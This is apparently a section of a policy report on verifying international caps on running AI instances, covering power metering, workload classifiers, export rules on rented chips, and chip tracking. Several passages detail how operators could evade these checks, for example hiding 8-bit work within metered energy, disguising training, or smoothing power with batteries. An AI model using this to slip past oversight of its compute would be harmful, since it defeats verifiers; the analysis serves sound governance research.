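The overhead is the energy the chip uses whether or not it is computing, plus the energy for other needs such as cooling. The verifier can't find the number of operations just by subtracting the overhead and dividing by the energy per operation, because the energy per operation varies widely. A meter measures only the total, so a few operations that each use a lot of energy can give the same reading as many that each use little.

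Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy an Nvidia A100 used per operation when multiplying matrices, in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format made a 13.5-fold difference. The values being multiplied made a 1.9-fold difference, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying other numbers. Where the data sat in memory made only a 4% difference. They could not control the chip's clock speed, which they estimate from the literature adds a factor of about 1.5.

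An operator could therefore do its declared work cheaply, let the verifier believe it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Two things limit how much it can hide, the spare energy and the spare time on the chips:

hidden work = the smaller of (h × (r_high − r_low) + v) ÷ r_hidden and (1 − h) × γ

Hidden work is a fraction of the chips' capacity, meaning what they could do at full speed in the declared number format. The other symbols are:

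- h: the share of that capacity that the declared work uses.
- r_high and r_low: the highest and lowest energy per operation that the declared work could plausibly have.
- v: the uncertainty in the overhead, divided by the chip's maximum operations per second.
- r_hidden: the lowest energy per operation at which hidden work can run.
- γ: how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs than the declared one.

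For declared work in 16-bit numbers on the A100, the energy per operation lies between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and v is 0.13. Hidden work in 8-bit numbers uses as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation and runs up to twice as fast. At the illustrative operator's 30% utilisation, the energy limit is (0.3 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90, and the time limit is 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. Metering therefore cannot rule out hidden arithmetic equal to about 90% of capacity, three times the declared amount. Without a meter, only the time limit would apply, so in this case the meter lowers the limit on hidden work by about a third.

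In the worst case, at 42% utilisation, the hidden work could reach 116% of capacity. It can exceed 100% because the faster format allows more operations in the same time.

These figures are upper limits. They assume that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested hiding work on a second A100. They compared an honest run with one that did the same declared work on data that took less energy to process, then added hidden 8-bit work until the energy use matched. The second run hid work equal to between 19% and 41% of capacity, depending on utilisation. Where it hid 41%, the formula's upper limit was 72%. The true worst case for this chip is thus somewhere between 41% and 116%, and even the lower figure is more than the illustrative operator's entire declared workload.

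### What widens or narrows the remainder

Idle power is one source of uncertainty. The A100 drew 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and a 5% allowance for meter error widens that range to 41 watts. The operator decides which state the chip is in, so the verifier has to allow for the whole range.

Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter, which a verifier could not trust. A meter on the supply cable would also pick up power conversion and cooling, and they expect both to widen the remainder. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters could measure a whole data centre, but the verifier would then have to estimate and subtract the electricity used by everything other than the AI chips. Measuring each chip precisely instead may mean redesigning the servers and installing thousands of sensors.

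Chips also differ in efficiency. Three more A100s of the same model were within 2% to 3% of the original, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test other generations or cooling systems. In a data centre, the operator can also choose how to spread its declared work over thousands of chips and several number formats, which the single-chip formula does not cover.

The verifier can narrow the remainder by learning more about the work. The conditions in each row of the table apply in addition to those in the rows above. The middle column gives the published worst case across all utilisation levels. The last column applies the formula to the illustrative operator, which declares 3.75 million instances, assuming its chips behave like A100s.

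| What the verifier can rely on | Remainder, worst case | Hidden instances possible at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| The meter and the declared number format | 116% of capacity | 11 million |
| Re-runs of the declared work, at a known clock speed | 34% | 3.6 million |
| Hidden work that costs at least as much energy as the tested model layers | 7.1% | 730,000 |
| Chips that were warm throughout | 5.9% | 570,000 |

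Memory would probably stop the chips from serving as many instances as the first row allows.

The second row assumes that the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the declared work, which no verifier can measure today. Without it, re-running the work on trusted chips doesn't show how much energy the work should have used, and Kimpson and colleagues put the remainder at about 100% of capacity. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed from the chip's magnetic emissions. The 34% also assumes that the verifier's chips closely match the operator's. With a larger mismatch, such as might arise between different makers' chips, the figure rises to about 54%.

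The biggest improvement is in the third row and concerns the hidden work itself. Multiplications by zero use the least energy but compute nothing useful, so Kimpson and colleagues measured a layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, running on real text in 8-bit numbers. It used 2.5 to 3.2 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying by zero. They warn that other useful work might use less. Assuming this energy use is more reasonable for hidden instances than for hidden computing in general, since an instance has to run a language model, but a more compressed model or a newer chip could still use less energy.

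One of the paper's other restrictions helps only with training. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case in the first row falls from 116% to 66%. The paper treats this as a fair assumption for training a frontier model, but a verifier counting instances could not make the same assumption, because operators often run models in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

### From a remainder to a number of instances

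Suppose the verifier has narrowed the remainder to 5% of the illustrative operator's 10^20 FLOP/s. At 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per instance, that leaves room for 625,000 hidden instances, a sixth of the declared number. The share is so large because the declared work uses only 30% of capacity.

This calculation treats the 5% as arithmetic actually done, as Kimpson and colleagues define it. If the 5% is instead a share of chip-hours, the hidden work would run at the same 30% utilisation as the rest, and there would be room for only about 190,000 instances. If an agreement allowed "5% unexplained compute" without defining the term, the number of instances that could be hidden would be uncertain by a factor of three.

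Both numbers are for streams that write continuously. The earlier corrections for long inputs and for waiting are each about fivefold and work in opposite directions, so they almost cancel.

The tests on Pythia also give a rough idea of how much power an instance uses. At 2.5 picojoules per operation, one illustrative instance adds about 20 watts to a chip that is already switched on, so a megawatt that the operator cannot explain could come from 50,000 such instances. Each instance would add less power on more efficient chips.

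The period the account covers also matters. An average remainder of 625,000 instances over a month could mean 625,000 hidden instances running all month or 3.75 million running for five days. To check a cap on the number running at any one time, the verifier would need an account for each hour or day.

Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors outside the chip are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share, probably in the early years of a verification system. The same percentage amounts to more instances as algorithms become more efficient and fleets grow. A cap set well below the dangerous number could tolerate an undeclared share of 5%, but a cap meant to keep two rivals within a few per cent of each other could not.

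### What power traces reveal about the type of work

Power use can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 25 non-AI workloads and of 17 open models during training and inference. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training is easy to recognise because each step ends with an update to the weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip's power dips briefly. Inference does not update the weights, so it lacks this dip.

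Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises. The hardest disguise to detect mixed a lot of real inference with training that updated only a small set of added parameters, and the classifier caught 48% to 88% of these recordings, depending on the model. Adding a check for the power dip raised this to at least 98%.

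A verifier would need a probe on every chip it wanted to monitor this way. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mislabelled about 3% of the other work as training.

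Five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier produced 20 families of disguise. On families it had not been trained on, the classifier averaged about 92%. It did worst, at 43% to 87%, on disguises designed by someone who could examine an earlier version of it. It did best on work spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6%, which is encouraging because serious training always uses many chips. The method depends on genuine readings, so it has the same problems as secure firmware and signed reports.

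A meter for a whole facility would be the easiest to install and protect. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a rhythm in the total power. When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power rises and falls in step. The rhythm drifts as slow chips hold up the others, so the method tracks it over time with a technique used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second.

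Only one of the eight disguises tested seriously weakened the method. An operator could hide up to 73% of five-minute windows by varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree. Over a whole day, the method still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In an experiment with a very small language model, training with this disguise also took 93% more compute to reach the same quality.

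Kimpson and colleagues generated all of the power traces from a mathematical model. They based the training part on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real data centre. This is a serious gap because the false-alarm rate depends on how inference behaves.

### Why these detectors cannot count instances

All three studies are designed for agreements on training. In each, inference is the permitted activity that training must be distinguished from, and the method treats all inference as one category, regardless of how many streams are running.

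The methods also discard the information that a count would need. Doubling the number of instances would mainly raise the level of power use, but Gargiulo and Kulp's probe cannot register a steady current, and their classifier ignores signal strength. Kimpson and colleagues' method compares each stretch of the trace with its own typical level, so that a slow change in total power does not look like training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier drops measures of the level of use in its second stage, partly because a cheating operator could imitate them. These choices are sensible for finding training, which differs in kind from inference. A server writing 100 streams does the same kind of work as one writing 50, only more of it, and measuring how much more is subject to the same wide margins as compute accounting.

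The detectors could still help count instances by showing which chips are available for inference. Epoch AI's estimate implies that about 620,000 of OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents were doing something other than serving models. An operator subject to a cap on instances could understate its count by declaring that some of its inference chips were training.

The published tests all look for training disguised as inference, but a cap on instances would give operators a reason to disguise inference as training. Kimpson and colleagues explicitly leave out operators that imitate the rhythm of training, because this would not help to hide a training run, though it would help to hide instances. The researchers also mention that some ordinary inference may have a similar rhythm, such as large batches of requests processed offline or servers that only read prompts. A verifier would have to re-run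 samples of the declared training to be sure that it was real.

### Official energy reporting

Some governments already collect electricity data from data centres for energy policy. Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation implementing it, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report to a European database every year. They report their total electricity use and that of their computing equipment separately, so a verifier would not have to estimate the cooling. But the required figures do not separate AI chips from other servers, or inference from training. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and the public sees only totals for countries and for the EU.

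American data are coarser. Form EIA-861, the US Energy Information Administration's annual survey of electricity companies, records sales by broad class of customer, such as residential, commercial and industrial, so a data centre's consumption appears only as part of the total for its class.

Annual figures would be of little use for checking a cap even if they covered AI chips alone. Doubling the number of instances for two weeks would add at most about 4% to a year's electricity use, well within the margins above. A site just under the EU threshold could also run up to 25,000 of the illustrative instances, at 20 watts each, without reporting anything. Official data might help a verifier notice an unknown site or a declaration that is wrong by a large factor, but the verifier would still need its own meters.

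### Generators and batteries

An electricity company's records cover only what passes through its meter, but many data centres have backup generators, and some generate part of their regular supply on site. Hidden computing adds to the electricity used, so the verifier looks only for totals that are too high, and power from an unmetered generator never appears in the total. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They also suggest comparing the meter readings with the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat that the building gives off. Heat is a useful check because it does not depend on where the electricity came from.

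Batteries are less of a problem for checking total energy use, because they have to be charged first. Running 625,000 hidden instances for an hour would take about 13 megawatt-hours, and a battery charged from the metered supply would only move that consumption to another time. This would make a short burst harder to notice, but the monthly total would still include the energy used.

Batteries are a greater threat to the detectors that look for a rhythm. A battery that discharges while the chips compute and recharges while they exchange results could make a facility's power use look flat without slowing the training. The operator would have to pay for the equipment, its wear and the energy lost in each cycle. It might also install a battery for an innocent reason, because grid operators want AI facilities to smooth their demand. Kimpson and colleagues did not model such a battery, but they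 suggest putting a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, whose charging would follow the same rhythm. If the battery is inside the server racks, the verifier's meter has to be inside them too.

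## Whose instances they are when chips are rented or abroad

A meter on a data centre measures everything that runs there, whoever it belongs to, but a cap applies to an operator. The metered total equals an operator's total only if that operator uses every chip in the building and none anywhere else. To count an operator's instances, the verifier has to add up those on the operator's own chips, on chips it rents, behind other firms' interfaces and in its foreign subsidiaries, without counting any twice.

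### One firm, two clouds and three countries

Suppose that a developer based in country 1 directs 180,000 simultaneous streams, all figures being invented:

- 100,000 run on its own chips at home.
- 50,000 belong to its subsidiary in country 2, which rents 2,000 chips there from Cloud A.
- 30,000 run on a rival's model, which the developer's agents use over the internet. Cloud B hosts that model in country 3.

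Everyone then honestly reports what they know. Cloud A cannot look inside the machines it rents out, so it reports the number of chips, and the verifier converts that number to streams at the illustrative rate of 37.5 per chip.

| Party | What it reports | Streams |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, country 1 | Streams on its own chips | 100,000 |
| Subsidiary, country 2 | Streams it directs | 50,000 |
| Cloud A, country 2 | 2,000 rented chips | 75,000 |
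| Cloud B, country 3 | Streams it serves to the developer | 30,000 |

A regulator in country 1 who receives only the first figure will underestimate the total by 44%. A verifier who adds all four figures gets 255,000, which is 42% too high, because the sum counts the subsidiary's streams twice, the second time as an estimate from chips. The total also changes if the verifier counts agents instead of streams. For example, the 30,000 streams in country 3 add no agents if they are questions that agents at home send to a second model.

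The parties could avoid double counting by agreeing on one rule for assigning each stream to an actor. Assigning streams to the owner of the chips is the easiest rule to check, but it would count only 100,000 instances as the developer's, and a firm could stay under any cap by renting. Assigning them to the company that trained the model would count against the rival 30,000 streams that it does not direct. Assigning them to whoever directs them best suits the purpose of a cap but is the hardest to check, because the cloud company has to find out who its customers are, who owns them and whom they are working for.

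### The American rule on rented chips

The US government has begun to require some of this information, for a different reason. Since 2023 American rules have barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but the companies could apparently still rent them in other countries. Singapore-based Megaspeed, now under criminal investigation over suspected chip diversion, served Chinese customers from Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts such rentals. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while the Bureau was still collecting comments. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.)

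A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). Restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

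A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both, so the rule avoids the confusion over number formats that affects Aguirre's proposed cap. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. In 16-bit numbers, that threshold is about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, three-quarters of the level at which Aguirre would make companies report a system.

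Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* describes the rule as requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in these countries to identify their end users. The requirement reaches the data centres mainly through their suppliers, in four ways:

- Before a sale, the seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first.
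- The seller has to tell the buyer in writing that the restriction also applies to later changes of use.
- If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to restricted companies after delivery, the Bureau treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved.
- A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to such companies has to obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that applying by then is not enough, and that this provision does not define a significant volume.

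The rule also covers two of the routes in the example. It adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work over a network. It also applies when the restricted company is not the direct customer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data centre provides computing "for" a restricted company if its customer, from any country, trains models for that company, helps to train them or supplies it with models. The last case includes a Chinese firm that rents no chips and only sends requests to someone else's interface.

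A second American test assigns a data centre by share of use. The Bureau now interprets a 2023 control as requiring a licence if a restricted company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. It says the control always meant this, and advises companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves.

Several kinds of computing fall outside the new control:

- **Recommender systems.** Data centres need no licence for computing that serves only to rank or suggest products and content, as long as the Bureau receives a report naming the customer, the TPP provided and the checks made. Systems that generate text, images, software or other content do not qualify. Katten notes that the preamble seems to give recommender systems only 90 days, which conflicts with this exemption.
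- **Data centres in the United States.** National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, so the rule does not reach a Chinese company that rents them.
- **Smaller rentals.** Access to 12 million TPP or less needs no licence under this control, though the majority-use test may still apply.

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Bureau will decide applications under both requirements case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists among the open questions what criteria the Bureau will use and what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no licence after 90 days.

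### What the rule would tell a verifier

The number of instances that can run under the threshold varies widely with the hardware. On the illustrative figures, 757 H100s, which fall just under the threshold, could run about 28,000 instances. Based on the AA-AgentPerf results, 757 H200s could run about 1,060 coding agents, while 222 GB300 chips, also just under the threshold, could run about 12,800. A limit fixed in TPP therefore permits about twelve times as many agents on the newer hardware.

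TPP also does not depend on time. A customer with access to 500 chips has the same aggregate TPP whether it uses them for an hour or a year, but its average number of instances over the year would differ by a factor of nearly 9,000. TPP is a property of whole chips, so it is hard to divide among customers who share a server. If a batch of 50 streams includes five from a restricted company, the company's share could be a tenth of the chips or all of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies will have to devise their own way to measure TPP across all their customers, and considers it unclear whether they must add together the TPP of separate restricted customers.

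The records companies produce under the rule would give a verifier some of the facts it needs, but only for a limited set of customers.

| Record | Contents | Use for a count |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks that sellers collect | Whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer | Shows who is behind some of the streams |
| Report for the recommender exemption | Customer, TPP provided, checks made | Amount of computing per customer, but not for language models |
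| Monthly report for the five countries | Parties and their ultimate parents, destination, end users, product, TPP, quantity, date | Shows which American-owned companies received how many chips |

The monthly report, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), does not include the models the chips run or the work they do. The recommender report gives the amount of computing behind each named customer, the figure a verifier most wants, but by definition it covers only systems that don't write text. None of the three contains a number of streams, a batch size or a start and end time. At best, the verifier would learn how many chips to put into the formula for a ceiling on instances, and that ceiling can be thirteen times the true count.

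Even the chip count would be incomplete, because the rule totals chips for each data centre or linked group, not across everything a company rents. If five unconnected providers each rented 222 GB300 chips to a company that was a minority user at each, none of them would need a licence under the new control. Together they could host about 64,000 of the company's agents. Checking a cap on that company would mean combining the providers' customer records, which no one is required to do under the rule.

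Some side effects of compliance could help a verifier more than the required paperwork. Katten advises data centre owners to track the computing they allocate to each group of related customers across linked sites, and to write audit rights into their contracts. The tracking records would be close to the ledger that a count would need. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing for restricted customers from the rest. A verifier could then meter the separated chips without having to divide shared batches.

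The most useful idea to carry over is the ultimate parent. If Cloud A knew that its customer in country 2 belonged to the developer in country 1, the verifier could match the two reports and drop the duplicate. Joint ventures would still be a problem, because the verifier would have to assign their instances to one parent or divide them, whereas an export control depends only on whether a restricted parent is behind the customer.

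### Identifiers for agents

Tracing chips to a parent company does not reveal which streams are the same agent. If each agent carried an identifier wherever it ran, the verifier could match records from different clouds directly. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance, for example a particular chat session, just as an aircraft has a registration as well as a model number. Anyone dealing with the instance could then look up information about it, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions.

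In the example, each of the subsidiary's 50,000 streams would have one identifier, which would appear both in its own log and in any record that an attested server on Cloud A's chips produced. An identifier could also link each sub-agent to its parent, so the parties could count agents and streams from the same records. But an operator could understate its count by giving many copies the same identifier. Detecting this would require comparing records and finding one identifier in two places at the same time.

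Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most warranted where AI systems could have a large effect on the world, such as when they make payments or contact people. The people and companies dealing with these systems can refuse any instance that lacks an identifier, so operators have a strong reason to give one to a customer service agent. They have almost no such reason for research agents, which may rarely deal with outsiders. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents, for example, may spend whole days writing and testing code without dealing with anyone outside the company.

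Arbel and colleagues propose a register of owners instead. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court, and its registered ownership ties an AI's actions to people the law can reach. That settles thin identity, but the register would not show the number of instances. One A-corp might run a single stream or 100,000 of them, and could switch between the two without amending its entry. The incentive to register is also limited, because it comes from the benefits of legal status, which an agent working inside its owner's company does not need.

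Neither scheme covers models with openly released weights. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own chips, so no provider can issue an identifier or keep a log, and the developer doesn't know how many copies exist. Requiring identifiers in the official version would achieve little, since users can run the weights with different serving software. Refusing to deal with unidentified agents would limit what these copies could do in public, but not how many ran.

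Chips are easier to trace than model weights, and American export law now concentrates on chips. Along with the new controls, the November rule removed the only licensing category specific to model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the government had never enforced. Chips still have their own category in the export rules.

### What rival states would have to accept

The American rule does not need the consent of the countries where the data centres are, because it attaches conditions to American chips. The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Another American rule, in the Federal Register, imposes similar conditions on licensed sales to China, including that the buyer screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. China is unlikely to accept these arrangements as the basis of a treaty, because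 they collect information about its companies, pass that information to Washington and leave data centres in the United States outside the new rule.

A reciprocal version would need two declarations from each state, one listing the instances its companies direct worldwide and one listing the instances on its territory by parent company. In the example, country 1 would declare 180,000 streams for its developer, and the three countries would declare 100,000, 50,000 and 30,000 on their territory. If the lists disagree, someone has made a mistake or left something out. The check fails if a country stays outside the agreement. Without country 3, the territorial lists would add up to 150,000, and country 1 could leave out the other 30,000 streams without creating a discrepancy. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend on Malaysia, Singapore and other countries that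 host rented chips for both sides.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement between states on AI may depend on whether each can check that the others comply. The checks must also be acceptable to the states. A list of who rents how much computing, and where, would show a rival which companies are growing and perhaps which are about to train a new model. A cloud company's customers may also include banks, hospitals and ministries that never agreed to such disclosure. One remedy would be to compare the declarations on the jointly trusted clusters that Cankaya proposes for re-running logs, and to release only each operator's total and the entries that do not match. The states would still have to decide who investigates a mismatch, and the investigation would reveal confidential information.

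*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete claims that can be checked in mutually acceptable ways. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

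A goal such as "no more than a million AI workers" needs much more detail before anyone can check it. A checkable claim would be that a named company and its subsidiaries direct at most a million simultaneous streams, averaged over each hour, of models above a stated size. Each of the three approaches could support a different part of that claim. Inspectors or embedded evaluators could check the counting rule and the list of subsidiaries. Cryptographic proofs could show, without revealing the declared entries, that they add up. Meters, taps and security hardware could limit what the declarations leave out. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. Their paper is meant to support those talks, and the two governments have not adopted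 it.

Military systems are probably the hardest to verify. Neither government is likely to let a rival inspect computers that plan operations or analyse intelligence, and the European Union's energy reporting rules for data centres already exempt those that serve only defence. If a cap on instances had a similar exemption, exempt systems could run more instances than the cap allows. An exempt site with 20,000 GB300 chips could run 1.15 million coding agents, based on the AA-AgentPerf results.

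The exemption would also have to apply to sites rather than customers. Armed forces rent commercial cloud capacity, and if their streams were exempt wherever they ran, an operator could label any unexplained stream as military and the verifier would have no right to inspect it. If sites were exempt instead, the verifier could count each one at its hardware ceiling, as with old chips, and subtract that number from the state's allowance. This would keep the work secret but reveal how many chips the military has and of what kind. A state that refused to disclose this could ask for a fixed military allowance, but its rival would still need a way to check whether the real number of chips was within it.

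## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

The checks described so far only cover sites the verifier knows about. An operator could pass them all at its declared data centres and still run another million instances at an undeclared one. To rule that out, the verifier can track chips from the factory to their owners to see whether any are missing, or search for the data centres themselves. Researchers have studied both methods mainly as ways to catch secret training, which is easier to find than secret inference.

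### Why inference is easier to hide

Chips that train a model together exchange results about once a second over very fast links, so operators usually put them in one large building. Faults frequently interrupt training, and technicians often have to fix them by hand, for instance by cleaning a cable or plugging it in again. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

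Inference needs much less of this. Streams don't depend on each other, so a failed server stops only the streams it was running. Stored in 8-bit numbers, the illustrative model takes up 100 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 60 gigabytes left for caches. A site with 100 H100s could run 3,750 instances, which would together write about 600 kilobytes of text a second, roughly the data rate of one high-definition video. An operator could divide 100,000 chips among 1,000 such sites and run about as many instances as before. Agents at different sites could work together, since they only need to exchange text.

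Splitting a fleet across many sites has drawbacks. The largest models run most efficiently on dozens of closely linked chips, so very small sites would get less output from each chip. Each site also needs premises, electricity and someone to repair it, and each additional site means more people know about the fleet.

### Following chips from the factory

AI chips are easiest to track during production, because only a few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce limits on AI, describes the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

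Inspectors at these few plants could record each new AI chip, follow it through testing and packaging, and watch its installation at a declared site. States would refuse transfers to any other site by default and halt production at any factory inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new chips today, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build.

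The existing records are much less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide:

| Chips | What Epoch AI established |
|---|---|
| 15.7 million | The company that owns them |
| 1.12 million | That they belong to owners in China |
| 3.36 million | Neither of these (the owners are a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones) |

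Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the last two groups, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. At the illustrative rate, a million chips could run 37.5 million instances, ten times the illustrative operator's number. Based on the AA-AgentPerf results, a million H200s could run 1.4 million coding agents, and a million GB300s could run 57.5 million.

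That limit is probably too low for a cap on instances, because it leaves out chips whose owner is known but whose location is not. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or 3 million. At least 12.7 million others have a known owner but no published address. An operator could evade a cap without smuggled chips by putting some that it had bought openly in an undeclared building.

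Part of this gap exists because Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for the largest sites. Under a treaty, each operator would declare its sites, and the verifier could subtract the chips it found there from the chips the operator had bought. The operator would have to explain any difference, for instance by producing the broken chips it had replaced. This check works however many small sites the operator uses, but only if the sales records are complete and the chips stay where inspectors counted them.

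### Checking where a chip is

Chips can report their own locations between inspections. In one method, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with its secret key and returns it. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

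An operator can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner. To fake a location, it would have to extract the chip's key and install it in a device near the server. It could also disconnect the chip and claim that it was switched off or broken. Like attestation, the method is weak against stolen keys, older chips and data centres cut off from outside networks.

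The method is also imprecise, because real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. If the verifier accepts replies that take up to four milliseconds to allow for this, it can only place a chip within 600 kilometres. That may be good enough for export controls, which only need to distinguish Malaysia from China. It would not reveal that an operator had moved chips from a declared data centre to an undeclared one in the next town. To count instances, the verifier would still need inspectors to check the chips inside each declared building.

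Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could do such tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

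Nvidia has since partly confirmed this. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company will require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (smaller firms specialising in renting out AI chips) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. Customers would run this software on machines they control, so a verifier would need to know how well it resists tampering before relying on it.

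### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to Eastland, by early December congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. It had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

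The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method, such as location pings, on-site inspections or statements from the companies. ZDNet Korea's article on the committee vote, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, describes the approach as light regulation. The committee's version did not require location tracking or a remote off switch, accepted some existing security practices, and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness. Eastland reports that the text changed little after that.

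*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, raises two objections to the committee's version. That version allows "periodic" inspections, which an operator could anticipate and prepare for by moving chips, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The first objection is more serious for counting instances, because inspectors whose visits are expected could find every declared chip in place even if some are elsewhere for the rest of the year.

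The Act would help a verifier find chips that had gone to the wrong country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where an American operator could hide them, or chips from Chinese makers. A treaty would need a register that covered both countries' chips, and neither country could run it alone.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, is a test of how well existing methods can follow chips after a sale. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Bloomberg review of trade records, which found that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. It rented much of this to the Chinese company Alibaba. At $30,000 each, that sum would buy about 150,000 H100s, enough for more than 5 million illustrative instances. The real number of chips is probably lower,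 because the total includes other equipment and some newer chips cost more.

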